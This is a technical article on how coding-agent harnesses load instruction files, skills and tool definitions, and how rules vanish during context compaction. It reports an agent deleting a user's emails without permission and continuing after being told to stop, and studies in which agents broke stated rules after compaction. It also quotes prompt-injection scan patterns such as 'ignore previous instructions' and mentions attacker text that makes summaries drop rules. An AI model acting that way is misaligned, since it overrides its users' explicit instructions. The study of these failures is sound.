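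Most projects are well below the limit. A 30 KiB file has about 5,000 words, roughly ten times the typical length that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues measured. Large repositories with many levels of folders are more likely to exceed the limit because several files share the space. *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* (2026) gives this as a reason to manage the limit. A team can raise it in a configuration file in the repository, but Codex applies that file only after the developer marks the project as trusted.

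OpenAI also suggests splitting large files across nested folders. This helps only if the text moves to a folder that isn't on the path from the project root to the working directory. For the session in services/payments, moving 10 KiB of search-engine rules from the root file to services/search frees 10 KiB, but moving them to services/AGENTS.md frees nothing because Codex loads that file too.

### What "override" means

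OpenAI's page uses "override" in two senses. An AGENTS.override.md actually replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, and Codex never loads the replaced file. If a developer creates services/payments/AGENTS.override.md to try a new test command, Codex won't load the cents rule until somebody copies it into the override or deletes the override.

OpenAI also says that files closer to the working directory override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". The earlier guidance stays in the prompt, so if the root file specifies decimal amounts for money and the payments file specifies integer cents, the model receives both rules but can follow only one. Anthropic instead describes Claude Code's files as concatenated "rather than overriding each other".

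A later position may make a rule more likely to prevail, but doesn't guarantee it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, a sentence near the start of the instructions overrode a project file that came after it. The payments file should therefore name the rule it replaces, for example by saying that the root file's rule about decimal amounts doesn't apply in its folder. Deleting the conflicting rule, or limiting it to the folders where it is correct, would be even better.

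### More gaps in Claude Code

Claude Code's --add-dir option gives an agent access to a folder outside its working directory, but doesn't load that folder's instruction files by default. A developer could start in services/web, add services/payments, and have the agent edit refund code without the cents rule in its context. Setting the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_ADDITIONAL_DIRECTORIES_CLAUDE_MD makes Claude Code load instruction files from added folders. Anthropic's list of the files loaded this way doesn't include AGENTS.md, so the company would still need a CLAUDE.md in the payments folder.

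The claudeMdExcludes setting lets a team in a large repository skip other teams' instruction files, but it can exclude more than intended. Claude Code combines the patterns from every level of settings, so a broad pattern in one developer's local settings can keep a shared file from loading on that machine alone. The organization-managed CLAUDE.md is exempt.

A mistake in a path-scoped rule can keep the rule from ever loading or make it load in every session. A pattern with an unmatched square bracket, such as "photos [2024/**", matches nothing, so a rule with no other pattern never loads. If the field is named "path" instead of "paths", Claude Code ignores it without an error and loads the rule in every session. The same happens if the block of settings at the top of the file is malformed. Loading a rule when it isn't needed wastes some space in the context, but if a rule never loads, the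 agent works without its instructions and nobody may notice.

The 4 MiB limit matters less because a team would exceed it only by accident, perhaps by importing a generated file. A text file of that size would contain roughly a million tokens, enough to fill the largest context window Anthropic offers on most of its models. Claude Code skips the whole file if it exceeds the limit, whereas Codex would keep the beginning.

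Some gaps last for only a few versions. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, investigated why the new AGENTS.md support didn't work on a machine with telemetry (the usage data a program sends to its maker) turned off. Szypowicz put an AGENTS.md containing a made-up code word in an otherwise empty folder and asked Claude Code for the word. Each configuration needed two sessions, because Claude Code fetched a setting from Anthropic's servers in the first session and didn't use it until the second. With telemetry off, Claude Code couldn't fetch the setting, so it treated the feature as unavailable and skipped the local file without a warning.

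Anthropic removed this dependence in version 2.1.281, a few releases after the feature first appeared. Before then, a company whose developers had turned telemetry off for privacy could have read the release notes for 2.1.277, deleted its CLAUDE.md files as redundant and left its agents with no project rules. Even in later versions, the first session after an upgrade from 2.1.276 or earlier sometimes can't load AGENTS.md.

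### Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and Hermes

Other harnesses differ at nearly every step. The entries for Gemini CLI, Copilot and Cursor come mainly from the *AI harness engineering compatibility matrix*, so they describe these tools as of May 2026.

| Harness | Reads AGENTS.md by default? | Where it looks | If it finds several files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Only if no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md exists | Working directory and all folders above | Joins them |
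| Codex | Yes | Project root down to the working directory | Joins them, one per folder |
| Gemini CLI | No; needs a setting | Home folder, workspace and parent folders | Joins them |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | Depends on the Copilot product | Sends all of them |
| Cursor | Yes | Project folders, including nested ones | Combines them; the deeper file takes precedence |
| Hermes | Unless a higher-priority file exists | Git root down to the working directory | Uses one type of file and joins the copies along the path |

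Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, looks for files called GEMINI.md. It loads no rules from a repository that has only AGENTS.md unless the user adds that name to the list of files it looks for. The AGENTS.md website still lists Gemini CLI as a compatible tool and links to its configuration guide.

According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), the Copilot coding agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and two Copilot-specific formats. A team that keeps a separate file for each brand of agent may therefore give Copilot several of them at once, including any contradictions. The list also varies between Copilot products. Copilot in VS Code reads AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, but its documentation in May 2026 didn't mention GEMINI.md.

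Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has its own rules files as well as AGENTS.md. Each can apply always, when a file matches a pattern, when the model judges it relevant, or when the user asks for it. Team rules rank above project rules, and project rules above personal ones. If rules conflict, the earliest takes precedence, the reverse of what OpenAI says about Codex. Administrators can mark a team rule so that users can't turn it off. Personal rules apply only in the agent's chat, not when a developer highlights code and requests an inline edit.

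A documented rule can also fail because of a bug. Kyle (2026), in *AGENTS.md not read in worktree agents*, reported that agents in Cursor 2.5.26 did not read AGENTS.md when they ran in a worktree, a second working copy of the same repository. Kyle tested this with an AGENTS.md that told the agent to greet the user in a quirky way. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that the company was already tracking the problem.

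Hermes is an agent from Nous Research. Its documentation, *Context Files*, gives this order of preference for instruction files as of November 2026: .hermes.md, AGENTS.override.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Cursor's older rules file. Hermes uses the first type it finds and ignores the rest for that session. A developer who adds a .hermes.md with a few preferences therefore switches off their company's AGENTS.md, much as adding a CLAUDE.local.md does in Claude Code.

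Hermes limits the size of each file separately, so a long root file doesn't reduce the space for the payments file. The limit depends on the model's context window and is at least 20,000 characters unless the user sets another figure. When a file is too long, Hermes keeps the beginning (up to 70% of the limit) and the end (up to 20%), and puts a note between them. In the documentation's example, a file of 25,000 characters loses 7,000 from the middle. Codex would cut the end instead, so a rule that must reach both agents is safest near the top of its file.

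Hermes also scans each project file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. The patterns include "ignore previous instructions" and "cat .env", a command that prints a file of passwords and keys. A company might reasonably write a rule such as "never run cat .env", and that sentence could cause Hermes to discard every rule in the file. Nous Research allows for this problem in the user's personal SOUL.md, which normally loads with a warning, but not in AGENTS.md. When Hermes blocks a file, it leaves a message in the context saying so.

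### What the AGENTS.md format settles

AGENTS.md is a plain Markdown file with no required fields. On their website, the format's maintainers describe it as a README for agents. It gives agents a predictable place to find build steps, tests and conventions that would clutter a page for human readers. *CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that more than 60 tools supported the format by February 2026 and that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, looks after it.

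The shared AGENTS.md convention covers the file's name, its text format and the idea that a file closer to the code is more specific. Each harness has its own rules for how far to search, how much text to keep, whether to expand imports and which other files take precedence over AGENTS.md. For example, the agent OpenCode uses CLAUDE.md only in a folder with no AGENTS.md, while Claude Code uses AGENTS.md only when there is no CLAUDE.md.

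Sarajčić takes this as evidence that AGENTS.md is "not much of a standard". One example is an import line, which some harnesses expand and others leave as ordinary text, so the same file can give two agents different instructions. Another complaint was that Claude Code left AGENTS.md out of its list of loaded files. Anthropic fixed that in version 2.1.280, but the broader criticism holds. The company's two small files already produce different results in Claude Code and Codex, and Gemini CLI wouldn't load either without a settings change.

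The case for a shared file is that separate copies drift apart. *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* describes projects where this happened with up to five instruction files, one for each tool. A team that corrects the cents rule in one copy can easily forget the other four. Users of Claude Code made a similar argument when they asked Anthropic to support AGENTS.md. In *Feature Request*, DylanLIiii wrote that CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one product while other agents were converging on a common name. With a single file, all the agents that load the rule get the same wording, though some agents may still not load it.

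Sarajčić's deeper objection is that separate agents that plan, write and review a change shouldn't receive the same instructions, because they have different jobs. This objection would hold even if every harness loaded the file identically. A reviewer that reads the builder's guidance may adopt the builder's assumptions, and an order to change nothing would suit the reviewer but stop the builder from working. Sarajčić has a stake in the argument as the maker of Kogen, a tool that gives each role its own instructions, but the argument is still a good reason to keep role-specific directions out of AGENTS.md.

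It is a weaker reason to have no shared file, because some decisions bind every agent that touches a project and the code may not reveal them. van der Lee's example is a ban on using Combine, an Apple programming framework, in new code. The existing code may still use Combine, so an agent that copies it would break the rule. Sarajčić argues that rules for everyone belong in mechanisms that can enforce them. That suits the migration rule better than the cents rule, which permissions can't enforce and a test checks only in the cases somebody thought to include. The planner, the builder and the reviewer all need to know that the company stores money as cents, and a reviewer without the rule could approve a refund stored as 19.99.

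## Working out which tool documentation and skills the model sees

A harness finds instruction files by name and loads them without input from the model. Tool documentation and skills usually load in stages, and the later stages load only if something selects them. Suppose the company gives its agents a database server with a migration tool, and moves its migration procedure out of AGENTS.md into a skill called db-migrations. The rule against migrating production is now in the tool's description and the body of the skill, but an agent can reach the database without loading either.

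### What an MCP server supplies

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a prose description and a schema for its parameters. It can also supply instructions about the server as a whole, such as what kind of task its tools handle and when the model should look for them.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analysed 10,831 MCP servers and found widespread deficiencies in their tool descriptions. When several servers did the same job, a good description raised a server's chance of being selected by up to 260%. Accuracy and an explanation of what the tool does mattered most for vague requests, while completeness mattered more for specific ones. If the company wants agents to use its own migration tool, which can refuse to run on a production database, it has to describe the tool well enough for the model to choose it.

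### Full definitions, or names and a search

A harness can send every tool's full definition with every call. Alternatively, it can send only the names and let the model search for the definitions it needs. Claude Code has both methods and uses search by default for MCP tools. As of late 2026, it works like this:

1. At the start of the session, Claude Code loads the names of the MCP tools and the server instructions. It leaves out the tools' descriptions and schemas.
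2. When the model wants a tool, it calls another tool named ToolSearch with a query.
3. The search compares the query with tool names and descriptions and returns up to five tools by default.
4. Each result is a reference. According to finisky, in *Deferred Tool Loading in Claude Code*, Anthropic's API server then inserts the full definition into the model's context.
5. The model can now call the tool. The definition stays in the context until compaction removes the messages in which the agent found it.

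Core built-in tools such as Bash, which runs shell commands, load in full from the start.

Other harnesses also defer tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex defers MCP tools by default and ranks search results by matching words. Hermes replaces deferred tools with three general ones for searching, describing and calling. By default, Nous Research also has Hermes list the deferred tools with the first sentence of each description, up to 60 characters. If a description reads "Applies a schema migration. Never use on production," the list omits the warning. GitHub says that Copilot's command-line agent loads in full any tools that a custom agent lists by name, unless the custom agent's author turns deferral on.

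The same tools can load differently from one session to another. Claude Code's `auto` setting loads tool definitions at the start if they total less than 10% of the context window and defers them otherwise. An upgrade can also change how tools load. In version 2.1.304, Anthropic turned on tool search for agents that are built with its software development kit and send requests through a gateway, which is a company's own server between the agent and the model. After the upgrade, a rule in a tool description that used to be in the context from the first call is absent until a search returns the tool, even though nobody at the company changed a setting.

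### What deferral saves

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) built a test set of 120 tools on six MCP servers, modelled on real deployments. Sending all the definitions used about 47,300 tokens per call, or 394 per tool. Suppose a tool's name takes 10 tokens and the agent finds five tools in a single search at the start of a session of 100 calls.

| | All definitions | Names and one search |
|---|---|---|
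| Names only | – | 120 × 10 = 1,200 |
| Full definitions | 120 × 394 ≈ 47,300 | 5 × 394 = 1,970 |
| Tokens per call | 47,300 | 3,170 |
| Tokens over 100 calls | 4,730,000 | 317,000 |

Deferral cuts the tokens that tools use by 93% but adds one call for the search. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but it still takes up room in the context. Under the `auto` setting, Claude Code would load these 120 tools in full for a model with a one-million-token window, where they take up 4.7%. With a 200,000-token window, they would take up 24%, so Claude Code would defer them.

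Loading fewer definitions can also help the model choose the right tool. Anthropic says selection gets less accurate once more than 30 to 50 tools are loaded. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model with every definition in its context picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. On a separate set of 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, too many to fit in the context, the best search method reached 81.6%. Deferral makes very large catalogues usable, but the agent in that test still sometimes missed the right tool. Anthropic says loading everything at the start is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten tools.

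### The stages of a skill

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, has a name and description at the top and instructions (the body) below. The folder can also hold other files, such as reference documents and scripts.

| Stage | Text added to the context | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | Name and description | The harness finds the skill and has room to list it |
| Invocation | Body of SKILL.md | The model judges the skill relevant, or the user invokes it |
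| During the work | Further files | The model opens them |

The middle stage usually depends on how the model reads the description. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that this stage uses no registry or fixed test. A user can bypass the model's judgment by typing the skill's name, but only if they remember that the skill exists.

The model may also read only part of a skill's body. In December 2025, a prompt in Codex's source code included the instruction to open SKILL.md and "Read only enough to follow the workflow" (Willison, 2025). By May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent Skills* described Codex as reading the full file. Rules in reference files are still less certain to load, because Codex opens those files only as needed.

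Claude Code has several ways of losing a skill before the model can consider it:

- A skill in a subfolder, such as services/payments/.claude/skills, is unavailable until the agent reads or edits a file in that subfolder. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* (August 2026), even a user can't invoke it by name before then.
- A developer's personal skill replaces a project skill with the same name. If a developer has a private db-migrations skill, the company's version disappears for that developer. Codex lists both.
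- If the settings block at the top of SKILL.md is malformed, the skill loads without a description. A user can still invoke it, but the model has nothing to match the task against.
- An author can set `disable-model-invocation` to stop the model from starting a risky procedure by itself. This also hides the description, so the model won't find any safety rules in the body.

When a developer uses Claude Code's --add-dir option to add a directory such as services/payments to a session, Claude Code adds that directory's skills to the skill list but doesn't load its instruction file.

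### Length limits

These limits come from Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, other documentation from Anthropic, and the pages by OpenAI and Nous Research.

| Text | Limit | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description (Claude Code) | 2 KB | September 2026 |
| Instructions from one MCP server (Claude Code) | 2 KB | September 2026 |
| One skill's description in the list (Claude Code) | 1,536 characters | August 2026 |
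| Whole skill list (Claude Code) | 1% of the context window | July 2026 |
| Whole skill list (Codex) | About 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters if its size is unknown | May 2026 |
| List of deferred tools (Hermes) | 4,000 tokens | August 2026 |

Claude Code cuts off tool descriptions and server instructions at 2 KB, about 330 words. A warning at the end of a long description won't reach the model even after a search returns the tool.

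When the skill list is too long, Codex shortens descriptions first and then omits whole skills, with a warning to the user. Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least, and Anthropic says the warning goes only to a debug log. That order is unfortunate for safety rules, because a skill for a rare and dangerous job will lose its description early, which makes the model even less likely to invoke it.

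Crosley's *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* describes a setup with 84 installed skills, five of which reached the model without their descriptions and without any visible error. The descriptions totaled 21,848 characters. When they totaled 9,885, Claude Code dropped none. Cursor users reported the same problem in a July 2026 forum thread, *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*. Posters there and OpenAI both advise putting the words that should trigger a skill at the start of its description.

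### Reaching the same result with a shell command

Even a well-described skill loads only if the agent sees a need for it. Suppose a developer asks for partial refunds, and the agent decides that the refunds table needs a new column. The shell tool is already in its context, and the repository contains a migration script. The agent can run that script without searching for the database tool or invoking the db-migrations skill, and because the command works, it sees no need for either.

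*CodeCompass* (2026) measured a similar choice. The system prompt explicitly told a coding agent to call an MCP tool before editing any file. The tool maps how parts of a program depend on each other. In 51 of 88 trials (58%), the agent never called it. On one group of tasks, where success depended on exactly the kind of relationship the tool maps, the agent used it in none of 30 trials. These agents had been told to use the tool, so a rule that exists only in an unused tool's documentation is even less likely to affect the work.

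### How often agents invoke a relevant skill

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested whether agents would use a skill containing documentation for new features that were missing from the models' training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published in January 2026, compares four set-ups:

| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
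| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill available, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

When the skill was available but the agent had no instruction to invoke it, the agent did not use it in 56% of cases. Adding an instruction to invoke it raised invocation to over 95%. Agents told that they must invoke the skill tended to miss details of the project, and they did worse than agents told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill.

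The experiment is good evidence that agents overlook skills, but weaker evidence that always-loaded text is better by 21 points. The AGENTS.md version contained an 8 KB index of file names, so the agent still had to decide to open the files. It also included an instruction to prefer those documents over the model's training, which may account for some of the gain. The test suite was probably small too. Every pass rate Vercel reports is consistent with a set of 19 tasks, in which case the gap between 79% and 100% is four tasks. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills* notes that other evaluations from early 2026 reached different conclusions.

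*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between agents. The researchers installed 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Each agent then did 40 security audits, so a relevant skill was always available, but the task included no instruction to use one.

| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent loaded a skill |
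|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 |
| Antigravity, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 13 of 40 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's capability drives skill use and that the harness matters little. The two Codex rows do show that the model matters, but capability is a doubtful explanation. Opus 4.8 found more flaws without skills than any model except GPT-5.5, yet never loaded a skill. The evidence that the harness matters little is also thin, because only DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in more than one, and it used skills so rarely in all of them that no harness could have lowered its use much. Limits on the space for listing the 83 skills might have played a part, though the study didn't test this. For the company,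 this means that a skill that loads every time in one agent may never load in another.

Models also tend to load the skill they need less often when they receive more skill descriptions. *SkillBrowser* (2026) varied the number of descriptions while keeping the tasks and the needed skill fixed. A small model loaded the needed skill 76.1% of the time with 4 descriptions and 48.7% with 32. A larger model's rate fell from 71.2% with 4 descriptions to 7.1% with 512. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested up to 30 skills and found that most of the drop came within the first 10, with little change after that, so it is unclear whether the decline generally levels off.

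When agents with larger libraries failed to load the right skill in *Skill-Use*, they had usually invoked no skill rather than a wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern, and also found that hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely restored loading. The relevant skill's description was therefore good enough, and the presence of the others caused most of the failures. A harness could select a few candidate skills before the model sees the list, but this adds delay and may leave out the skill that contains the rule.

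Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger test, now under way, in *Skill Roulette*. They plan 20,400 trials across four harnesses, each running Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They will repeat identical trials and vary the detail in a skill's name and description, the number of other skills (up to 139) and the wording of the task. They will also place the same discouraging instruction in a code comment, a document, an instruction file, the user's prompt and the system prompt. Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated files lacked this comparison, which may show how much a channel's rank matters.

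### From loading a rule to obeying it

A rule in a skill body takes effect only if the skill loads and the agent then obeys the rule:

chance of taking effect = chance of loading × adherence once loaded

The table below covers 1,000 hypothetical tasks in which the migration rule matters, assuming that agents obey the rule 90% of the time when it is in the context. The first two rows are based on Vercel's invocation rates.

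| Where the rule is | Never loaded | Loaded but broken | Loaded and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill body | 560 | 44 | 396 |
| Skill body, with an instruction to invoke the skill | 50 | 95 | 855 |
| Instruction file loaded at the start | 0 | 100 | 900 |

In the first row, better wording inside the skill could help in at most 44 tasks. Moving the rule into a reference file that the agent opens half the time would reduce 396 to 198. The problem is worse when a job needs several skills. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent that invokes each of four skills independently 60% of the time will invoke all four only 13% of the time.

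Not all of the 560 tasks would be violations, since many agents would leave production alone anyway. The loading rates also come from tasks about Next.js, and a skill containing a safety rule could load less often. A request for partial refunds doesn't mention migrations, so the model has little reason to connect it with db-migrations. To estimate the rate for its own rule, the company should test requests like that one, where the agent first needs the skill halfway through the work.

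The third row holds only if adherence stays at 90% in an instruction file, but Anthropic warns that every extra line in the file dilutes adherence to the rest. On these numbers, the instruction file still does better than the second row as long as adherence stays above 85.5%.

Most of the savings from deferral come from long text, and a prohibition is usually short. "Never run a migration against the production database" takes about ten tokens, or 1,000 over the 100-call session, compared with 4.7 million for the 120 tool definitions. The company can therefore keep that sentence in its root AGENTS.md and leave the long procedure in the skill. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* similarly assigns "never do X" rules to CLAUDE.md and reference material to skills, and recommends a hook for any rule that must hold every time. Loading all of a skill can make sense when the whole skill applies to every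 task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) puts its entire skill set in the system prompt for that reason.

If the company runs the database server, it can also put the rule near the start of the server instructions, which Claude Code loads before any search. For a tool that agents need constantly, the `alwaysLoad` setting loads the full definition at the start, including any rule in the first 2 KB of the tool's description. With either measure, an agent that is about to use the shell instead of the tool already has the rule in its context, though it can still disobey it.

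## Keeping rules in context during a long session

A rule that is in the context at one point in a session can be missing an hour later. Suppose the company now uses CLAUDE.md files. The one in the repository's root directory contains the migration rule and the customer-data rule, and services/payments/CLAUDE.md contains the cents rule. A developer starts Claude Code in the root directory, asks it to implement partial refunds and adds, "Don't push anything until I've reviewed it." The agent now has three of its four rules in context. The cents rule hasn't loaded yet, and the instruction about pushing exists only in the conversation.

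### Rules that load when the agent opens a file

In Claude Code, a subfolder's CLAUDE.md and a path-scoped rule load only when the agent reads, writes or edits a file they cover. As of October 2026, Anthropic also counts some shell commands as reading, such as printing a single file with cat or head. A search that prints matching lines from many files may not count, so an agent could learn a lot about the payments code without loading the cents rule.

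The rule loads only after the action that triggers it. An agent that starts by reading a payments file has the cents rule before it writes any code. But if it starts by creating a new payments file, the rule loads after the code is written, and the agent then has to notice the mistake and fix it.

Some rules may never load because the agent never opens a file that would trigger them. If the company limited its migration rule to files in a folder called migrations, an agent could run a script from that folder in the shell without opening the file, and the rule would not load.

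Long files may arrive incomplete. Since version 2.1.309, Claude Code has limited the size of each file that loads on demand:

| Context window | Model | Limit per file |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | Any | 40,000 characters |
| 1 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 200,000 characters |
| 1 million tokens | Later models | 150,000 characters |

If a file is over the 40,000-character limit, the model gets only the start of it and a note to read the rest. Until the model does so, the later rules are not in its context. Few files will be affected, since the limit is about 6,500 words. It doesn't apply to files that load at launch, so a very long payments file would load in full for a developer who starts in services/payments, but only in part for one who starts in the top-level directory.

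### What happens at compaction

Harnesses differ in the details of compaction, but most follow the same pattern. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how it works in OpenCode:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at about 90–95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarize its work so far.
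3. The harness discards the conversation and starts a fresh context. This contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Claude Code then puts some of the lost text back. Anthropic described the result as follows in late 2026:

| Where the rule is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md at the top of the project | Claude Code reads it from disk again |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Missing until the agent reads, writes or edits a file there |
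| Path-scoped rule | Missing until the agent uses a matching file |
| Skill the agent has invoked | Returns, but a long skill loses its end, and the skills invoked longest ago may not return at all |
| Conversation only | Survives only if the summary includes it |

In the company's session, the migration and customer-data rules return at once, but the cents rule returns only after another trigger. Claude Code also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, though for files over 5,000 tokens it restores only the path. The payments code may therefore be back in the agent's context. If this automatic re-read doesn't count as a trigger, the agent could make its next edit before the cents rule returns.

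Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive compaction to the top-level CLAUDE.md, or removing its path restriction. The company could add one line to its top-level file: "In services/payments, store money as integer cents." That line uses a few tokens in every session, including those that don't involve payments.

### What summaries leave out

The developer's instruction not to push survives compaction only if the summary includes it. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real Claude Code sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the constraints describing features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

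Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without knowing what it mustn't do. An agent can also recover many of the feature requirements by reading its own half-finished code, but it would find no instruction against pushing in the repository.

Losses accumulate over repeated compactions because the model writes each summary from the previous one. In another test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Results varied widely by model. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

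The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the test doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating. But developers who tune compaction by task scores might not notice that rules had been lost, because in the test those scores barely changed whether compaction happened earlier or later for the two models with one-million-token windows.

Two other studies found heavier losses. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) applied Claude Code's compaction prompt to the text of 20 real agent configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five. In actual use, Claude Code re-reads the top-level file after compaction, so these figures are a better guide to rules that exist only in the conversation.

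Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted single constraints into long conversations and found that summaries and other shortened versions kept 17% of them on average. Most of the models they tested were open-weight, and the constraints had little to do with the surrounding text. By contrast, over a third of the constraints in Salle and colleagues' sessions were feature requirements, which summaries usually keep. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 17% and 81%.

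A rule can also survive in a damaged form. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes rules that disappear, rules that become weaker, and rules that end up attached to the wrong thing. For example, a summary might turn "delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" into "clean up artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade. Searching the summary for "artifacts" would still find the rule but wouldn't reveal the change.

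### Chen's experiment

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what agents do after compaction. In each simulated session, an early message stated a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the user asked for something the rule forbade and supplied everything needed to do it. A program then checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule, for example by emailing an outside address.

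Seven models attempted nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. With the rule in the full context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule, the average violation rate was 47%.

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
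|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Email only people inside the company | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Change databases only in the approved region | 33 |
| Don't delete production database tables | 14 |
| Don't read a private access key | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's Social Security number | 0 |
| Don't disable audit logging | 0 |

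Violations rose by 50 points on average for the first five rules, which are organizational policies, and by 6 points for the last four, which are safety norms that models often follow without being told. The example company's customer-data rule has elements of both. Without the rule, a model may refuse to reveal a Social Security number but still email a spreadsheet of orders to a supplier. The cents rule is a house convention that a model has no other reason to follow unless it can copy existing code.

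#### Evidence that deletion is the cause

For five of the seven models, Chen used another model to check whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary contained it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing.

That comparison alone could mislead, because the tasks in which rules survive may also be easier. Chen tested GLM-5.1 with and without the rule in its context. The model broke no rules in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but it broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to 0%.

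Chen also tested three models with the organizational rules placed in different channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 points when it was a memory entry and 33 points when it was tool output. It had no effect when the rule was in the system message, because the test harness preserved that message. Any text that the harness restores after compaction should be protected in the same way. Claude Code, for example, usually sends the top-level CLAUDE.md as a user message but restores it after each compaction.

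#### Which model writes the summary

One model can write the summary while another continues the work. Chen crossed three models in both jobs, with 15 episodes for each pairing. The table shows the share in which the agent broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

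GLM looked immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in about half the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. The summarizer's effect is well supported, but the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% across agents.

A harness that uses a cheaper model to write summaries could therefore lose more rules, even if the user's chosen model stays the same. The agent may also do worse work. Salle and colleagues found that summaries written by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered GPT-5.4's score on a research-replication benchmark from 0.59 to 0.43, though they made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's.

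#### How far the 30% figure applies

Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for summaries. Tightening it from 300 words to 15 cut the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and raised violations from 7% to 28%. A product that allows long summaries may therefore have a violation rate well below 30% after a single compaction. But long sessions are compacted several times, and in a separate test by Chen, violations reached 78% after four rounds.

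The method of shortening the context also matters. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, and ordinary summaries led to violations in 26%. A method that always kept the oldest message led to none, but only because the rule was in that message. It wouldn't protect an instruction that a user gives halfway through a session.

Chen saw similar failures with software that developers use to build agents. In 20 trials of each setup, DeepSeek broke the rules 65% of the time with a summarizing setup in LangGraph and 100% of the time with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops old messages. Chen also found that someone who controls text the agent reads can use it to make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

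### An inbox incident and an attempt to reproduce it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails without permission (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction at that point.

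Yue's account of what happened is first-hand, but the explanation is Yue's own diagnosis. Yue had already removed the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files but wondered whether one remained, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent also carried on after Yue told it to stop, and the loss of the earlier instruction can't explain that.

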